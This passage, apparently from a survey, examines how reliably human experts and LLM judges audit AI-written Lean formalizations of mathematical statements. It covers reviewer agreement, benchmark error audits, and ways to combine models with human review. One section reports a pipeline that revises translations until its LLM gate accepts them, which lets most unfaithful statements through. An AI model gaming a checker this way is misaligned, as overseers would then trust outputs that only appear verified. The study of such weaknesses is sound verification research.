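Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two reviewers agree on 75% of the statements, kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. If each had rejected half the statements instead, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 75% would give a kappa of 0.5.

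Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is low when most items share one verdict, because reviewers would agree on most of them by chance. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed on 92.6% of the items they labelled, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly all the labels were "correct". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether AI models follow written rules, reports the same effect, since most responses complied.

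For the 69 rejected translations, kappa was between 0.12 and 0.27. These values are low partly because the verdicts were uneven. A common adjustment, which treats the two verdicts as equally likely and so sets chance agreement at 50%, raises kappa to between 0.39 and 0.49. But the reviewers also agreed on only slightly more of the agent's translations than the roughly 58% to 67% expected by chance, given the acceptance rates in the table above.

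### Errors that the majority accepted

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Across the two samples with three readers, the majority accepted 60 translations, and checks in Lean later showed that at least three of them (5%) are unfaithful. B-081 uses an unordered sum, A-008 lacks the hypothesis a ≤ b, and A-094 has the wrong group operation. Two of these were among the 13 that the majority had accepted from the agent's rejected translations, so in both cases the human majority overruled a correct objection from an LLM judge. There may be more unfaithful translations, since nobody has checked all the others in the same way.

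In B-081, the one reviewer who objected was right, but majority voting discards such objections. If three reviewers each missed an error 20% of the time, independently, the majority would miss it in 10.4% of cases, but all three would miss it in only 0.8%. It would be better to reread the statement whenever any reviewer objects. The extra work would be modest, since only ten of the 44 Aristotle translations that both LLM judges and the human majority had accepted had a dissenting reviewer and would have needed discussion.

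*ReForm* (2025) introduced ConsistencyCheck, a set of 859 pairs of source and formal statements that experts labelled as consistent or inconsistent. In *Fyan* (2026), Zhao, Zou and colleagues re-checked 300 of these pairs, half with each label. They changed 56 of the 150 "consistent" labels to "inconsistent" but none of the "inconsistent" labels to "consistent".

If the new labels are right, the original experts caught 150 of the 206 errors in this sample, or 73%. But Zhao and colleagues applied a single criterion throughout, so some of the 56 changes may reflect a stricter standard rather than an oversight. They also have an interest in the outcome, because their own auditing tool raises more alarms than the simple LLM judge they compare it with, and under the new labels most of the tool's apparent false alarms count as correct warnings.

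### Audits of published benchmarks

People wrote or checked the formal statements in many of the standard test sets for AI provers, so later audits of these sets show how many errors they missed. Researchers have audited ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate exercises, at least four times. Poiroux (2024) posted the first figure, an estimate, in *ProofNet fix* on the Lean community's forum before the fuller study with colleagues.

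| Audit of ProofNet | Statements with errors |
|---|---|
| Poiroux | More than 25% |
| Poiroux and colleagues | 118 of 371 (32%) |
| *ReForm* | 38.5% |
| *Ground False* | 204 of 367 (56%) |

The audits didn't all use the same version of ProofNet or the same standard, so the rising numbers don't mean that each team was more careful than the last. *Ground False* has the most thorough count, 204 statements, because it combined Lean checks, an LLM judge and human review. Of these, 104 are false. One counterexample is enough to prove a statement false, but whether a true statement is faithful to its source depends more on the auditor's judgment.

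The choice of standard matters even more for miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems. *ReForm* reports errors in 16.4% of its formal statements, whereas Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 (over 60%). Only 16 of the problems were impossible to prove. Many of the other corrected statements had been easier than the original problems, for instance because they supplied the answer that a contestant would have to find. An auditor who checks only whether the theorem is correct would pass many of these easier versions.

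Corrected collections can still contain errors. Poiroux warned users that some mistakes might remain and that new ones might have been introduced. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checking programs on ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet, and found a counterexample to one statement. They also reported three counterexamples in each of the two new versions of miniF2F that Ospanov and colleagues describe as fully verified. A theorem with a valid proof can't have a counterexample, so the two teams may have examined different copies of the files.

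In total, the programs examined 10,318 problems from 13 versions of five benchmarks and produced 4,833 warnings. Only 398 warnings came with a proof that something was wrong, and half of those concerned axioms in ProverBench. The versions also overlap, so the totals count some problems several times. For these reasons, the totals are a poor measure of how often the original reviewers made mistakes.

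*Ground False* gives better figures for comparing benchmarks. It applied its method to six other benchmarks and found that between 4.8% and 60% of the statements in each were unfaithful. It attributes most of the difference between benchmarks to how carefully people assembled them.

### How faulty statements distort scores

A benchmark score is the share of problems that an AI system solves. False statements lower the score. Because 104 of ProofNet's 367 statements are false, even a perfect prover could solve at most 72% of them. Statements that are too weak raise the score, which can partly cancel out this effect, so a plausible overall score does not show that the statements are sound.

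Ospanov and colleagues measured both effects. They had one AI model translate the competition problems into Lean and another prove the results, and then had people compare each proved theorem with the original problem. These are the results for one pair of models, the Kimina autoformalizer and the prover Goedel-V2-7B, on the test half of miniF2F:

| | Original miniF2F | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
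| Lean accepted a proof | 77.5% | 74.2% |
| Lean accepted a proof, and the theorem was not a drastic simplification | 49.2% | 69.7% |

The corrections lowered the first score by about three points and raised the second by about twenty. On the original set, more than a third of the apparent successes were proofs of drastically simplified problems. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the corrections had little effect.

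Many tests of translation compare a system's output with the benchmark's own formal statement. A perfect translator could therefore match only the roughly 44% of ProofNet statements that are faithful, while a system that repeats the benchmark's mistakes gets credit for them. Both effects reduce the measured difference between good and bad translators.

### Statements that already had proofs

A theorem statement still needs review after it has been proved. Lu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FormalEvolve*, describe a system that generates many translations of a problem, keeps those that compile and that an LLM judge accepts, and passes them to a prover. They then audited 161 theorems with complete proofs from this system and two simpler ones.

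| | Faithful | Partly faithful | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet (132) | 93 | 13 | 26 |
| CombiBench (29) | 18 | 4 | 7 |
| Total (161) | 111 (69%) | 17 (11%) | 33 (20%) |

"Partly faithful" statements are incomplete or much narrower than the source, and "severely wrong" ones are vacuous or about the wrong mathematical object. Nearly a third of these theorems were not faithful, even though they had passed the compiler, an LLM judge and Lean's check of the proof.

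Lu and colleagues also audited 150 ProofNet translations that the judge had accepted, whether or not they had been proved. Of these, 128 (85%) were faithful, compared with 70% of the proved ProofNet theorems. The comparison is rough because the two samples cover different problems and slightly different systems. But we would expect proved theorems to be faithful less often, unless the prover can prove faithful statements as readily as weakened ones.

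In Lu and colleagues' audit, more than one person read some of the proved theorems, and these readers agreed on 92% of the labels before discussing their disagreements. If the three labels were as common in this subset as in the whole audit, kappa would be about 0.83, far above the values for Zhang and colleagues' reviewers. Severe errors may be easier to agree on than the borderline cases that an LLM judge has rejected. Lu and colleagues don't report how many theorems had more than one reader or whether those readers worked independently, so we can't conclude much more from the 92% figure.

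### What a clean audit shows

An audit that finds no errors, such as the one of M2F's 875 statements, can still put an upper bound on the error rate. Suppose each of n statements has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, and the reviewers never miss an error. The chance of a clean audit is then (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the error rate after a clean audit. For 875 statements, the bound is 0.34%, or three statements.

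If the reviewers catch only a fraction s of the errors, p has to be larger to have the same effect, and the bound becomes 3/(sn):

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Chance of a clean audit if 1% of statements are wrong | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong statements at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 6,600 | 0.34% | 3 |
| 80% | 1 in 1,100 | 0.43% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 in 80 | 0.7% | 6 |
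| 20% | 1 in 6 | 1.7% | 15 |
| 10% | 1 in 2.4 | 3.4% | 30 |

For the second row, the chance that a statement is wrong and the reviewer notices is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, so the chance that reviewers flag none of the 875 statements is 0.992⁸⁷⁵, or about 1 in 1,100. A catch rate of 80% seems plausible for careful experts, since it is close to the 73% from the ConsistencyCheck sample. When two of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers agreed about a rejected translation, the third agreed with them 77% to 84% of the time. But nobody has measured the catch rate for the experts who read M2F's statements.

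If 1% of M2F's statements were wrong, the audit caught 80% of errors, and mistakes were independent, the chance of a clean audit would be 1 in 1,100. At least one of these three assumptions is therefore probably false. The 1 in 1,100 figure is not the probability that 1% of the statements are wrong. To calculate that, we would also need to know how likely each error rate was before the audit.

The weakest assumption is that the reviewer misses each error independently. Suppose nine of the 875 statements are wrong. If the reviewer has a separate 80% chance of noticing each one, the chance of missing all nine is 0.2⁹, or about 1 in 2 million. But if all nine use `HasSum` where the book means ordinary convergence, a reviewer who misunderstands `HasSum` once will probably misunderstand it every time, so the chance of missing all nine is closer to 20%. Such clusters are likely because large textbooks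 often reuse the same definitions.

The M2F result is also surprising because the experts rejected no faithful statements. Reviewers sometimes wrongly reject them, as in case B-091, where the majority rejected the injective homomorphism. If experts wrongly rejected 1% of faithful statements, they would pass all 875 statements in a set of perfect translations only about once in 6,600 audits. The M2F experts may have resolved their doubts before recording a verdict, or they may have read generously, which would also make them miss more real errors.

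### Ways to catch more errors

Blinding, or hiding information from the reviewer, takes almost no effort. A reviewer who knows that a colleague has passed a statement, or that it has a complete proof, may read it less critically. The reviewer also shouldn't know which system wrote the translation, especially if they helped build one of the systems. Mixing suspicious statements with ordinary ones helps too, because a reviewer who expects every item to be wrong will read differently from one who expects most to be right.

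A second independent reader catches some of the errors the first misses, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many remain. Suppose the first reader finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, of which 8 are the same. The first reader caught 8 of the second reader's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 80%, so the total is probably about 12 / 0.8 = 15. Together they found 14, which leaves about one. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot, as the missing a ≤ b in A-008 seems to have been. The method also gives no answer when neither reader finds anything.

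For a clean audit, planting errors is more useful. Someone other than the reviewers alters some correct statements, mixes them in with the rest, and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 16 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who notices every missing "n > 0" may still accept `HasSum`. The three errors that the majority missed would make good models. The organizer also has to keep a list of the altered statements so that they can all be restored before anyone uses the code.

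More checking produces more objections, and many of them may be wrong. If 1% of 875 statements are unfaithful, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors but also rejects 10% of the faithful statements will raise about 94 objections, of which only seven will be correct. If 30% of the statements were unfaithful, about 77% of the same reviewer's objections would be correct. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about LLM judges, using a formula from medical testing. As translation systems make fewer errors, projects therefore need a good way to tell valid objections from mistaken ones.

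Asking the objector for a counterexample is often the quickest way to settle a disagreement. One ProverBench problem claims that positive fractions p/q can approximate any real number α to within 1/q². Niels Voss pointed out in the Zulip Chat Archive that this fails for α = −2, because every positive fraction is more than 2 away from −2. The counterexample takes seconds to check and shows that the source is wrong as well as the Lean version. In case A-030, the set containing only the zero matrix could have settled the reviewers' disagreement.

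A Lean statement that is true but too weak has no counterexample, so the objector should instead give a case that the source covers and the Lean statement doesn't, such as the alternating harmonic series for B-081. For B-091, neither kind of example exists, because the translation covers every pair of groups that the exercise does. A project can state in its instructions whether a property supplied by a type counts as stated, and apply that rule to every statement.

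## Whether AI models can share or replace the human audit

Expert reviewers miss errors and disagree with each other, so an AI model can be a useful extra reader without being perfect. Replacing the expert with the model is riskier, because nobody would then read the statements that the model wrongly passes.

### The case for a human gate

In the audit of M2F, Wang and colleagues let language models pick out suspicious statements, but only a human expert could pass a statement as faithful. A language model had written the statements, and a model that reviews them may misunderstand the same things. If both models take `HasSum` to mean ordinary convergence, for example, the reviewer will approve the writer's mistake.

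Wang and colleagues also describe an error that models missed. FATE-H is a set of 100 algebra problems with ready-made Lean statements, and M2F proved 96 of them without help. One of the other four was impossible to prove because its Lean statement was inconsistent. M2F's failed attempts showed where the problem was, and expert review confirmed it. The language models the researchers had tried as checkers, including GPT-5.2 Pro, did not flag it.

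A single example can't show how often models miss errors, and the people who compiled FATE-H had missed this error too. Proof attempts wouldn't have exposed a statement that was too weak.

There is broader evidence that models tend to agree with one another. Zhang and colleagues used two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, and Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Much of this agreement is legitimate, since most of those translations are probably faithful, but the second judge rarely rejects anything the first accepts.

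Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives an idea of how much less. If the errors of n judges all have the same pairwise correlation ρ, averaging their scores is as good as averaging the scores of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For nine judges and ρ = 0.44, that is about two independent judges.

People can miss the same errors too, as the two reviewers did when they accepted `HasSum` in case B-081. A model is most useful if it catches errors that people miss, as an LLM judge did in cases A-008 and A-094.

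### Eleven mistakes in fifty reviewed statements

The best evidence for adding models to a human audit comes from the 50 *Annals of Mathematics* theorems. Browning and colleagues first reviewed each of their handwritten Lean statements in depth. They then ran AI audits with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, and Claude Fable 5 again, in that order.

Their instructions asked each model to compare the Lean file with the paper and look for subtle errors, including in the definitions. The model could test definitions on special cases, or try to prove or disprove special cases of the theorem. It was not supposed to reproduce the paper's proof, but a much simpler proof or a disproof would be welcome, since either would suggest a mistake in the statement. Each model saved its suggestions on a separate branch of the project for people to review.

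| Result of the AI audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant problem | 32 |
| The published theorem lacks an assumption and is false without it | 7 |
| The Lean statement has a mistake | 11 |

People checked the findings and fixed the problems before releasing the collection. The human review had therefore missed mistakes in 11 of 50 statements (22%), even though the reviewers were experienced and had written the statements themselves. Nobody has found another mistake since the release. By 2 October 2026, people had submitted valid Lean proofs of 40 of the statements, which shows that those 40 are true, although some could still be too weak.

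Browning and colleagues don't report how many of the models' objections were wrong, so we can't tell how much work it took to check them. They also didn't have a second team of mathematicians audit the statements, and such a team might have found the same eleven mistakes. The models read statements that experts had already corrected, so the result is not evidence that models could have done the whole audit alone.

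### How well two judges match people

Zhang and colleagues tested LLM judges more directly. Their rule accepts a translation if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro give it at least 9 out of 10. They compared this rule with the human majority's verdicts on Aristotle's 59 translations:

| | People: faithful | People: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Rule accepts | 44 | 2 |
| Rule rejects | 3 | 10 |

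The rule and the majority agreed on 54 of the 59 translations, or 91.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 82% to 96%. That count includes six translations that didn't compile and so needed no judge. On the other 53, the rule matched the majority 48 times.

The majority was wrong about B-081 and arguably about B-091, the injective homomorphism, but correcting both verdicts leaves the total at 54.

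Comparing a judge with a pooled human verdict can also make the judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which examined judges of software tasks such as summarizing code, found that this comparison often makes a judge appear to match or surpass people when the human raters disagree. It is fairer to give the judge and one person the same test. Zhang and colleagues took the translations on which two reviewers agreed and compared both the rule and the third reviewer with that shared verdict. The rule matched it on 93% to 96% of these translations, depending on the pair, and the third reviewer matched it on 80% to 98%. On this sample, the rule was about as good as another reviewer.

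They also applied the rule to their own AI agent, which translated 227 textbook statements. Although 198 translations (87.2%) compiled, the rule accepted only 131 (57.7%). The human majority accepted 13 of the 67 compiling translations that the rule rejected, and an expert confirmed 67 of 70 translations that the rule accepted.

If the same proportion holds for all 131 accepted translations, about 125 are faithful. Adding the 13 faithful translations that the rule wrongly rejected gives 138, or 61% of the 227 statements. The rule's figure of 57.7% is therefore close enough for comparing translation systems. The rule would be less satisfactory as the only audit of a textbook, because about six of the 131 accepted statements would be wrong.

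### A review in two stages

Zhang and colleagues then used newer models to find out why the judges had rejected a translation:

1. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean and the textbooks, reads the translation and the judges' reasons. It decides whether the translation is wrong, the judge is wrong, or the source statement is defective.
2. GPT-6.1 Sol reads the same material together with the first review, and gives its own classification.
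3. If only one of them finds a translation error, GPT-6.1 Sol makes the final decision after seeing both reviews.

To validate this procedure, they ran it on the same 69 rejected translations they had used to compare the human reviewers. The human majority considered 57 unfaithful and 12 faithful.

| What counts as an objection | Unfaithful translations caught | Faithful translations flagged |
|---|---|---|
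| The final decision | 47 of 57 (82%) | 4 of 12 |
| An objection from either model | 54 of 57 (95%) | 7 of 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol working alone | 46 of 57 (81%) | 4 of 12 |

The models were right to disagree with the majority on two of the four supposed false alarms in the first row, A-008 and A-094.

The first stage made little difference to the final decision. GPT-6.1 Sol kept its verdict in 27 of the 28 cases that went to discussion across all the study's runs. In the validation, it accepted seven translations that Claude Opus 5.5 had rejected and that people also considered unfaithful. When the aim is to find errors, a person should therefore see every objection from either model. In this sample, that would have caught seven more errors and added three false alarms.

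All 69 translations had already failed GPT-5.2's check, so the validation doesn't show how well the two newer models would do on statements that hadn't been flagged.

### When most objections are wrong

As with human reviewers, a judge's objections become less reliable as translations improve. Suppose that a share e of the compiling translations is unfaithful. The judge wrongly accepts a share m of the unfaithful ones and wrongly rejects a share f of the faithful ones. It then correctly rejects e(1 − m) of all translations and wrongly rejects (1 − e)f of them. The share of its rejections that are real errors is

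e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Here is Zhang and colleagues' example, in which m and f are both 10%, worked out for 1,000 translations:

| | 30% are wrong | 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful, rejected | 270 | 9 |
| Faithful, rejected | 70 | 99 |
| Unfaithful, accepted | 30 | 1 |
| Faithful, accepted | 630 | 891 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 79% | 8% |
| Share of accepted translations that are wrong | 4.5% | 0.1% |

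With these error rates, half of the rejections are mistaken when 10% of the translations are wrong. If fewer translations are wrong, most rejections are mistaken, but acceptances become more trustworthy. This assumes that m stays at 10%, which may be optimistic, since a better translator's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot.

The results for two newer translators, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, show the effect. This time GPT-5.2 was the only judge. It accepted 83% of each model's translations and rejected 54 that compiled, 25 from Astra and 29 from Opus. The two-stage review attributed only four of the 54 rejections to translation errors. It attributed 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defective source statements, and the other seven to one or both of those causes.

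Claude Opus 5.5 took part in this review, so it was partly grading its own work. But Lean independently confirms some of the mistakes GPT-5.2 made as judge. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 had rejected one model's translation and accepted an essentially identical one from the other. Lean proved nine of these pairs equivalent. In one pair the two translations had identical text, and GPT-5.2 had scored one 10 and the other 2. In another case, GPT-5.2 claimed that a product of two swaps was the inverse of the intended three-element cycle, but a Lean calculation shows that it is the intended cycle.

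The review misses about one error in six, so the 54 rejections may contain closer to five errors than four. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the two models' overall error rates are unknown.

Having the judge grade each rejected translation five more times didn't solve the problem. The judge still rejected 37 of the 50 translations that the review had cleared, and it now passed two of the four that had real errors. Requiring Claude Sonnet 5 to object as well kept all four real errors among the rejections, but raised their share only from 7% to 12%.

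### A gate that let most errors through

The evidence on model judges is less favourable in *FaithSieve*, an automatic proof grader that translates individual steps of a written proof into Lean. A language model has to approve each translation before Lean's result counts as evidence. The model scores the hypotheses (P), the conclusion (C) and the overall meaning (H) from 0 to 1, and the total is √(P × C) × H. A translation passes if this total and certain critical scores are high enough.

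Two experts read 135 of these translations without knowing the gate's decisions, and settled their disagreements before *FaithSieve* compared the results:

| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: faithful | 105 | 10 |
| Experts: unfaithful | 13 | 7 |

The gate accepted 118 of the 135 translations, and 105 of those were faithful, a precision of 89%. Accepting every translation would have given a precision of 85%, because 115 of the 135 were faithful. The gate accepted 13 of the 20 unfaithful translations, or 65%. With only 20 examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

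Of the 13, six were vacuous or trivial, five added or strengthened assumptions, and five made a weaker claim than the source. Some had more than one of these faults. Only seven of the gate's 17 rejections were correct.

The result may be poor because *FaithSieve* uses the gate's comments to revise a translation until it passes, which removes only the faults that the gate can detect. A project that uses a judge to improve its translations should therefore have someone else, or at least a different model, audit them.

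The gate is still useful for its original purpose, even if it is too weak to certify individual statements. On 350 olympiad-style proofs, *FaithSieve* with GPT-5.4 correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, 81% of the time, compared with 71% when the researchers loosened the gate.

### What the judge gets to read

Some judging errors come from missing information. For *TheoremGraph* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 compared results from papers with Lean statements. An expert checked ten of its matches and found five that the model had called exact even though the paper's result was only a special case or a different claim. The model had worked from short summaries that left out hypotheses and definitions, and it didn't have the definitions behind the Lean names.

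More information doesn't always help, however. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the relevant Mathlib definitions for 74 rejected translations that people had graded. With or without the definitions, it accepted the same 8 of the 16 translations that people considered faithful.

Hiding some information from the models can also help. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a judge that first removes all comments from the code, because an AI system wrote them and they may describe the code's intended meaning instead of its actual meaning. The judge then runs four checks. In two, a model translates the Lean code back into English without seeing the source, so that the translation can be compared with the source. In the other two, a model compares the code with the source directly. Each pair of checks uses two different models.

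### Dividing the work

The table compares four ways to divide an audit of 1,000 statements, 20 of which are wrong. I assume that a person recognizes 80% of the errors they read, that a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements, and that all mistakes are independent. In the last two columns, the judge misses 10% of errors, as in Zhang and colleagues' example, and 65%, as measured for *FaithSieve*'s gate, respectively.

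| Who reads what | Statements people read | Errors left if the judge misses 10% | Errors left if the judge misses 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything, without models | 1,000 | 4 | 4 |
| A model reads first, and people read what it rejects | about 110 | 6 | 14 |
| People read everything, then a model does, and people check its objections | about 1,100 | 1 | 3 |
| Two models read everything, and people read only the cases on which they disagree | about 180 | 1 | 10 |

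Having a model check every statement first, and people review only those it flags, saves the most human work. The high accuracy of the two-judge rule's acceptances supports this arrangement. However, people never see the errors that the model accepts, and *FaithSieve*'s results show the danger of this. The model should therefore be biased towards objecting. Ammanamanchi and colleagues designed their audit prompts this way, to catch as many errors as possible, and leave people to verify the findings. Wang and colleagues' form of triage is safer still, because an expert reads every statement whatever the model's verdict.

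The Annals audit supports having people audit the statements first and a model raise objections afterward. This costs slightly more than a human audit alone, but a poor model can do little harm as long as people check its objections before changing anything. Most of the objections may be wrong, so the model should include a counterexample or a short Lean proof with each one where it can.

The appeal of having people read only disputed cases (the fourth row) depends heavily on the assumption that the two models make independent mistakes. If they always gave the same verdict, nobody would read anything. GPT-5.2 and Gemini disagreed on 30 of the agent's 198 compiling translations. People who read only those 30 would have missed any error that both models accepted, such as the `HasSum` error in B-081.

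A variant sends people the cases that a single system is unsure about. Mohammad and Sheikh have a model propose claims that should or should not follow from the source, then use Lean to test whether they follow from the translation. The results give each translation a score from 0 to 1. Translations that score at least 0.93 pass, those below 0.78 fail, and people read the rest. In their tests, the method caught 89.6% of unfaithful translations, compared with 63.3% for an ordinary LLM judge, and wrongly flagged 3% of faithful ones. At those rates, if 1% of translations were unfaithful, only about 23% of the method's warnings would be correct.

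A stronger model does not reliably settle disputes between models and people. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had GPT-5.5 regrade 25 proofs that cheaper models had passed and a person had failed. GPT-5.5 agreed with the person on 15 and with the cheaper models on 10. The proofs were in ordinary language, and graders can disagree about how much detail such proofs need.

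For a textbook that others will build on, the evidence favours having people read every target statement first and then having models audit the result. Models alone are enough for rough comparisons between translation systems, if someone has checked a sample of the statements they accept and a sample of those they reject. A project that wants people to skip the statements a model accepts should first plant realistic errors among its own statements and measure how many the model misses.
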